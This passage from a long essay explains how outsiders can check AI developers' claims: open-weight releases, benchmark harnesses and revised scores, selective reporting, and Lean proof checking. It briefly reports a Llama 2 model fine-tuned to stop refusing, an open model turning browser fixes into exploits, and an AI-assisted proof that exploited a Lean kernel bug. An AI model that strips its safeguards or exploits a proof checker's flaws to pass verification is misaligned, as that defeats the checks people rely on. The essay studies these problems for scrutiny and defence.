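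Other teams tried the method on smaller models and published those weights too. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several, including Open Reasoner Zero, which rose from 64.6% to 83.9% on MATH-500. That gain is suspect because the model started from a Qwen model, but its score also rose from 0% to 15.7% on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the starting model. Part of the AIME gain may come from learning the answer format, though Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored only 7.3% on the same test. The replications are good evidence that DeepSeek's method works, at least on a smaller scale.

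In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about its training data and the model's safety, and toned down descriptions that made R1 sound human. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, told Science News that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", but he thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model.

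DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that R1 had been trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the reviewers that it had not copied OpenAI's reasoning examples, though its base model was trained on web pages that may contain AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer who works at Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other labs' results suggested the method was good enough without such examples. Checking whether DeepSeek used them anyway would require the training data.

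The cost is also hard to check. DeepSeek put R1's training at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Outsiders can at least ask whether the larger figure is possible. The base model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek says it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

DeepSeek calculated its $6 million training cost from roughly 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. For that number of chip-hours to be right, each chip would have averaged about 330 trillion operations a second, around a third of the H100's limit of 990 trillion. DeepSeek's H800 chips do arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so the figure is plausible. But outsiders can check only the model's size from the weights. They have to rely on DeepSeek for the number of tokens and the chip-hours, and the total leaves out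 salaries, earlier research and failed experiments.

### Open weights and open source

People often call R1 and Llama open source. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. To qualify, a system must be free for anyone to use, study, modify and share for any purpose. The developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

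R1 has a permissive license but comes without full training code or data. Llama also lacks these, and its license bans some uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can search the data for test questions directly instead of trying to get the model to reproduce them.

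Critics accuse companies of open-washing when they describe a model as open source but withhold what the term implies. In a 2024 survey of more than 40 systems, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse concluded that many were "open weight" at best. They warned that the label could bring legal advantages, since the EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties.

Meta replies that no single definition of open source suits AI. The Open Source Initiative's definition is also a compromise. It does not require developers to release the training data itself, partly because the law sometimes forbids sharing it, as with medical records, and some critics think this makes the definition too weak. For checking claims, the "open source" label matters less than which files the developer has released.

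### Misuse

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model can add a filter, ban a user or shut the model down, but it can't do any of this to copies people have downloaded. People can also train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues did this to the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

In an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users had not yet received them. An attacker who did this on their own computers would leave no record with a model provider.

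Supporters of open release answer that defenders can use the same models. The Firefox result is useful to browser makers because it gives them a reason to ship fixes faster. Supporters also argue that a release should count as harmful only for what it adds to the tools attackers already have, including closed models. In July 2024 the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Models were far less capable then, so that conclusion may not hold for today's models.

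The balance between the value of scrutiny and the risk of misuse differs a lot between models. Releasing KataGo and HRM exposed mistaken beliefs about both at almost no risk, because nobody can do much harm with a Go program or a puzzle solver. With a strong general model, scrutiny is more valuable and misuse could be much worse. Developers can keep most of the safeguards by letting selected researchers run a private copy, but then the developers decide who can examine the model.

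### The gap to closed models

The strongest models are closed, so outsiders can't use any of these methods on the newest claims. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each one's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337 on an Artificial Analysis index. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

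Using its own index, Epoch AI estimates that open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. The true delay may be longer because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Public tests may also overstate open models' performance. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones.

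Developers can announce an open-weight model's scores days before they release its weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro's scores on October 23, 2026, and promised the weights by November 4. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying the model on launch day through Moonshot's paid interface, which was the only way to use it for the next twelve days. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra have no release date for their weights. If an open model matches their scores a few months later, that shows the scores are achievable, but it is no evidence that the closed models had achieved them when their developers said so.

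## Benchmark scores in announcements

When a developer launches a closed model, most of the evidence it gives for the model's capabilities is a table of benchmark scores. Outsiders can rarely rerun the tests exactly, because they lack the questions, the settings or the right version of the model. They can still ask how the developer produced each score, since every step in the process can raise or lower it.

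### From a model to a number

The developer first chooses which checkpoint to test, and customers may never get to use it. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists two test scores under Anthropic's Claude Fable that came from Mythos, a version of Fable with fewer safeguards. A developer's older models can also change after launch, and OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its comparison figures for them may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

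The developer then puts the model in a harness and limits its time or number of steps. ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, has a six-hour limit. OpenAI removed the limit for its own two models, and says this made little difference because the models work fast.

The number of attempts matters more for some models than for others. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four independent attempts (1 − 0.441⁴). The actual gain was much smaller, so there must be many tasks that Sol nearly always fails.

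Another AI model often grades long written answers. On HealthBench Professional, a test of health advice, OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers from Anthropic's models and adjusted the scores for length. Grading errors can be large. Correcting them accounted for part of Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 78% to 95% on CORE-Bench.

Finally, the developer decides which results to publish, as OpenAI does when it lists only each model's best score.

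### Astra on ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the ARC Prize Foundation's latest benchmark, a set of simple games without instructions. The model receives a grid of colored cells and a list of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

The foundation compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. To get 100%, the model has to finish every level in no more actions than that median, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that it finished 62.7% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

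ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies whose models it tests. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to summarize long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction.

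| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

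News reports usually compared 62.7% with 99.9%, but those scores come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. The adapter added 35.9 points at max effort and 45.1 at high effort.

Reasoning effort made a big difference to Astra's scores with the Standard harness and almost none with the adapter. Even with no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter. At that setting it should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from how the adapter handles a long history of moves. From medium effort upward, more effort also made the Standard runs cheaper, presumably because more reasoning helped Astra work out each game and finish it in fewer moves. Oddly, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort, but ARC Prize lists only one score for each setting, so readers can't tell whether that was chance.

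### Whether to use a common harness

OpenAI had criticized the Standard harness before Astra's launch. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes two problems its researchers found after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again on each move from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also began deleting the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

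OpenAI then ran the 25 public games with its own settings, which kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, use the same settings, and OpenAI trains its models to work that way. OpenAI argued that a test without these settings fails to show ability that customers get.

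ARC Prize responds that comparing models from different companies fairly requires a common harness. The Standard harness gives every model all the information it needs to solve each game and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. It accepts that the adapter separately measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it, and now reports both scores.

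The dispute is largely about whether managing one's own memory is part of the ability being tested. For a customer who will use Astra through OpenAI's interface, the adapter score is the better guide. But if every company supplies its own adapter, a difference between two scores may come from the adapters. OpenAI's adapter is also harder to inspect, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning it carries over, while anyone with the records of a Standard run can read the notes the model passed to itself.

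Neither argument justifies comparing one model's adapter score with another's Standard score, as OpenAI did in its launch post. The table lists Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and OpenAI disclosed only in a footnote that Astra ran with OpenAI's harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it repeated the comparison between Astra and Sol in its launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in about two months.

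Leaderboards can have the same problem. ARC Prize's *Results* has one column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists the adapter score for GPT-6 and the Standard score for GPT-5.6.

The foundation's December 4 end-of-year results show that the harness can also change the ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but only the Standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. The foundation's results page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter.

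| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 with the adapter. The adapter scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models much, while the Standard scores differ by up to 31 points. The Standard harness is now more informative for comparing the newest models, though few customers would choose to work with it.

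### Home-built harnesses

Other developers soon got near-perfect scores from models that had done badly in the official tests. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes running Claude Opus 5 in an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The harness saved every board to a file and let the model search the record and write programs to analyze it. The developers compared their score of 99.95% with the model's official score of 30.16%.

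Strands Agents doesn't name the set of games it used, but it was almost certainly the public set, since the agent wrote 734 scripts "across 25 games" and there are 25 public demonstration games. The official score came from the semi-private games. The two scores therefore come from different games and different harnesses, and Strands Agents also gave the model programming tools.

The harness is probably responsible for most of the gain. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games don't seem to be vastly easier. But a developer can play the public games, watch an agent fail at them and adjust the harness until it succeeds. Measuring how much of the improvement carries over requires new games. Strands Agents published its code, so ARC Prize or anyone else with unseen games could run that test.

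Near-perfect scores on the public games are now common. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems at 99.0%, 99.9% and 100%, with costs between $400 and $2,986. The developers reported these scores themselves, and ARC Prize says it won't check them except in extraordinary cases.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, openly describe another way to raise a score. They first ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game. If it scored below 80 on a game, they ran the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher of the two scores. The resulting average was 98.98%. Someone using AI for real work has no official score to tell them when to try the stronger model, so the result overstates what the same two models would achieve outside a benchmark.

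The ARC Prize competition guards against some of these problems by scoring the final entries on private games. Entrants also face fixed limits on hardware and time, and have no internet access. The winner on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using an open model compressed to run on one graphics card. That is higher than Astra's Standard score, though on different games. Frieder credits many design and training choices, none of which accounts for most of the result.

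### The figures OpenAI changed

OpenAI published the Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and reposted it later that afternoon with different benchmark figures. Forlini (2026) found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page and reported them for Fortune in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. OpenAI said it withdrew the post for a reason unrelated to the figures.

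| Figure | First copy | About 5:20 p.m. | September 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Sol, recent browser vulnerabilities | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

On September 4, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 83%. Astra's score on a coding test also rose, from 57.7% to 57.9%. Some changes favored OpenAI's rivals. On HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%.

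OpenAI told Fortune that "most evaluations have noise within a few percentage points," depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Snorkel AI's head of benchmark research, Vincent Sunn Chen, wasn't surprised, because these details often change in the last days before a launch. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy raised the possibility of "benchmaxxing," or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score.

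OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft it sent to journalists before the launch, and as 99.9% in the published post. The first figure matches ARC Prize's adapter score at max effort, the highest setting, and the second matches the score at high effort. OpenAI probably switched to the higher score, in line with its policy of reporting the maximum.

OpenAI told Fortune it might restore Sol's 5.5% because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. It then restored the figure, but said in a footnote that the 5.5% was an artifact of a limit on the number of turns that real customers wouldn't face. The two explanations leave it unclear which score is closer to what a customer would get.

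Chen suggested that companies say what changed about a test when they revise a score. OpenAI partly does this in Astra's system card, which has a dated change log. In an entry for September 22, OpenAI says it corrected Astra's HealthBench values because of a misconfiguration. The entry doesn't include the old or new values.

### The missing number of questions

Reuel and Hardy also complained that the system card doesn't say how many items the hallucination test has. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is large.

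If a model has a true error rate p and the developer tests it on n questions drawn independently, the standard error of the measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With an assumed 500 questions and a measured rate of 4.2%, it is

√(0.042 × 0.958/500) ≈ 0.009,

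or 0.9 percentage points. The interval would run from about 2.4% to 6.0%, so a second result of 2% would be slightly surprising. With 100 questions, the standard error would be 2.0 points and the change could easily be chance, since it would amount to about two answers. With 5,000 questions it would be 0.3 points, and something about the test must have changed.

Sol's rate fell by 2.8 points at the same time as Astra's fell, and both later returned to their original values. Random variation wouldn't usually cause this pattern. OpenAI may have changed something that affected both models, such as the grader or the set of questions, and then changed it back.

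The edit also made Astra's improvement look bigger. Sol hallucinates about three times as often as Astra in the original figures, and nearly five times as often in the temporary ones.

It also isn't obvious what the test measures. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities. This matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%, so the hallucination benchmark probably counts the model's false statements about itself. TNW reports that on a separate test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%. Both rates fell, but a customer who took 4.2% as the chance of a wrong fact would be badly misled.

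Sometimes readers can work out the number of questions from the scores. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems made by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI's figures for it fit a test of 41 problems:

- Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41.
- Fable 5.1's 87.8% is 36 out of 41.
- The 78% that OpenAI briefly gave Fable is 32 out of 41.

If that's right, Astra's lead over Fable is four problems. If Astra solved everything that Fable did and four more, that is weak evidence that Astra is better, because when two equally good models get different results on four problems, one model will solve all four one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). If Fable had solved only 32, the lead would be eight problems, and the same calculation would give one in 128. The page therefore gave readers good reason to think that Astra was clearly ahead that evening, but no longer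 did two days later.

### Reporting the best of several

A developer can also raise a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by chance. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. With two versions the gain is about 0.6 standard deviations, and with 27 it is about 2.0.

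If a developer tests ten versions of a model that each have a true accuracy of 70% on a 500-question test, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the best score would be about 73%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because developers normally give every version the same questions, so an easy set raises all the scores. The effect is largest on short tests. With the run-to-run variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on AIME, someone who ran one model ten times and reported the best run could expect to gain 8 to 23 points.

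In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site run by LMArena where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. LMArena let some companies test several versions privately and then publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the ratings differed by 17 points, so a developer can gain even by submitting the same model twice and publishing the higher score.

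LMArena objected that the researchers' simulations treated all the versions as equally good. Some versions are better than others, so a company that picks the top scorer is partly picking a better model. The objection is fair if the company releases the version it picked. The developer can then remove the remaining luck from the score by collecting new votes or by testing that version once on new questions.

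In April 2025, Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human votes. That put it in second place. Meta described the tested model as an "experimental chat version," but the weights it released for download were for a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested model to appeal to human voters. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd.

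Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. Luck in choosing among 27 versions can't plausibly account for a drop of 30 places, so most of the drop must have come from real differences between the two models.

### o3 and FrontierMath

Selection and undisclosed settings are harder to rule out when a developer also has the test questions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, where the previous best score was 2%. Epoch AI had created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI but did not disclose this until around the time of the o3 announcement.

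Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes a January 2025 Reddit post by Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician. Glazer confirmed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had the dataset, and said that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score. He personally believed that the score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. Epoch also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept to the agreement.

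Epoch planned to test o3 on 50 more problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Romer, the economist whose term "mathiness" Lipton and Steinhardt borrowed, considered this a sham because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve the problems in advance. A company can also learn a lot from the questions alone, such as which areas of mathematics to train on. Still, withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive and prevents a model from learning the answers by accident.

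Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch test o3 independently. But after OpenAI released the model in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test, and o3 scored about 10%.

OpenAI's 25% came from 180 problems and Epoch's 10% from a newer set of 290. The standard errors are about 3.2 and 1.8 points, so the 15-point gap is roughly four times the standard error of the difference, and chance is unlikely to explain it. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or that the different problems might have affected the scores. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version of o3, also reported that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products.

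OpenAI's original chart also included a lower score, measured with less computing power, that was close to Epoch's. The 25% may therefore have been accurate for a version and a setting that nobody could buy. Epoch's result shows that customers wouldn't have gotten the announced performance from the released model, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems.

### Old flaws and new ones

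Test questions can end up in a model's training data even if the developer had no special access to them. Many benchmarks draw on material that has been online for years, so a model may have learned the answers during training.

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have learned about these flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test using 20 serious flaws from the previous three months, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this test. Sol, which had scored 78.5% on the original test, also did far worse on the new one.

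A drop of 61 points is what one would expect if Astra had memorized many of the older attacks, but the new flaws may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some may not allow the kind of attack the test requires, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%. The test also covers only 20 flaws. A score of 39.0% isn't a whole number of flaws out of 20, so OpenAI must have averaged several attempts at each. Repeated attempts don't make up for having so few flaws, and the standard error could be as high as 11 points.

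Astra's 39.0% score is still better evidence of what it could do with a flaw it hadn't seen before than its 100% score is. To estimate how much memorization contributed, OpenAI would have to test Astra on V8 flaws of similar difficulty from before and after its training cutoff.

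## Machine-checked proofs and other outputs that can be tested directly

A benchmark score is evidence about a model, so checking one usually requires access to the model. Outsiders can test some other results even if the developer never releases the model. If a developer says its AI has factored a 300-digit number, anyone can multiply the factors to check. A programmer can run a new algorithm on fresh inputs, and a security engineer can try a new attack on a test machine.

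A published proof is also open to anyone, but a long one is hard to check by reading. People used the Adam optimizer for years before Reddi, Kale and Kumar showed that its convergence theorem was false. Proof assistants such as Lean check every step by computer, but until recently, writing proofs in a form they could check took too much work for most research. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

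### How Lean checks a proof

The first step is to write the theorem in Lean's language. Fermat's Last Theorem says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version that looks right but is false. It allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

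A person or an AI then writes the proof, often with short commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an equation. Lean expands these commands into a proof term, which records every inference.

A small program called the kernel checks this record. In Lean, a proof that P implies Q is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. When a proof applies such a function, the kernel accepts the output as a proof of Q only after checking that the input is a proof of P. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces.

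Finally, someone has Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs at most three standard ones. The list will also show any gap the author left, which Lean marks with the word "sorry", and any added axiom that asserts the theorem.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel can have bugs too. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

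The false proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate kernel written in another programming language. That copy had a different bug, which nanoda's developers had already fixed. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

A second kernel can catch errors that a proof assistant's own kernel misses. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no such case, and compared storing proofs for a second check to towing a spare car that breaks down as well. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialized in security, had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that a second kernel, nanoda, caught all of them. These mistakes turned up in a deliberate search for bugs, not in a published proof.

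De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, along with a proof that con-leche can't accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. Breitner (2026), who supervised con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* still treats unreviewed AI proofs as potentially malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them.

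### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. The code ran to 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions were more than 250,000 pages long.

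The formal statement takes up just one line in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1, and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Mathematicians already knew that the negative even numbers are zeros. The zeta function has no ordinary value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the statement excludes that point. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so there is little reason to suspect that anyone tailored the statement to fit the proof.

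Outsiders then ran these checks:

| Check | What it could expose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors |
| List the axioms | Gaps and added assumptions | Only the three standard axioms |
| Compare the theorem with Mathlib's statement | A proof of something else | Exact match |
| Check the proof again with independent kernels | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted |

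The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and gotten the same exported proof.

Anyone with a large enough server can repeat the check. Sutherland (2026) posted the exported proof, about 62 gigabytes unpacked, and the commands for checking it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Sutherland also posted its hash, a short code computed from the file, so that people can confirm they have the same copy. The checker Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche took just over 3 minutes on 64. The copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not check the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it, but a newer con-leche accepted it.

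On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) checked the original and then the rewrite in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. All six kernels accepted the rewrite, and its theorems matched the original statements exactly.

Neither version is an explanation that a mathematician can follow. Rubinstein is writing one with AI help, but its 265-page second draft derives the hypothesis from thirteen assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem is true but will need much longer to understand why. A conventional manuscript is written to be understood, but its proof may be wrong. Torres notes that a 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared on November 20, and that readers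 using AI reported problems in it within hours.

### Matching the statement to the announcement

People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already vetted its one-line statement. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions on the list. In the Xena post, he says that by far the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A careless mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false, and so impossible to prove, but some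 mistakes make a theorem easier to prove.

Lean code published with a paper may not cover the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem, though many readers would assume it did.

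Extra assumptions can be harder to spot, because an assumption written into a theorem's statement doesn't appear on the list of axioms. One mathematician had GPT-5.6 Sol spend eight days formalizing their paper, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026). The work exposed gaps that several AI reviews had missed, and Sol repaired them. But a later comparison with the manuscript showed that two branches of the main theorem in Lean still relied on assumptions that didn't follow from the paper's.

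The wording of an announcement needs the same care. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its proof shows the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in finite time. The proof covers a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force. The official prize problem allows such a force, but a casual reader could easily think that OpenAI had shown a fluid breaking down on its own. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge released a proof of the version without an outside force in November.

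### Lean proofs that differ from the paper

Even when the theorem matches, the Lean proof may use a different argument from the paper it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, begin with a simple example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². That product equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. Asked to turn this argument into Lean, Astra found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean's approval of that proof doesn't make the original argument correct.

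AI systems formalize a proof by revising Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the paper. If the written argument is wrong, an AI can succeed only by finding a different one.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found two mismatches. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function's derivatives using four more derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five, so its result is weaker. The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, where both the formula and the method of proof differ. The researchers accept that Lean establishes the theorem and don't say that the paper is wrong, but they argue that the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

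They also prove that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result covers every possible mathematical text, however ambiguous, so it doesn't prevent someone from comparing one particular paper with its code. The two mismatches are better evidence, although they affect someone who wants to reuse the lemma from the paper and not someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) concludes more generally that a formal result can be sound and still fail to certify the claim it accompanies.

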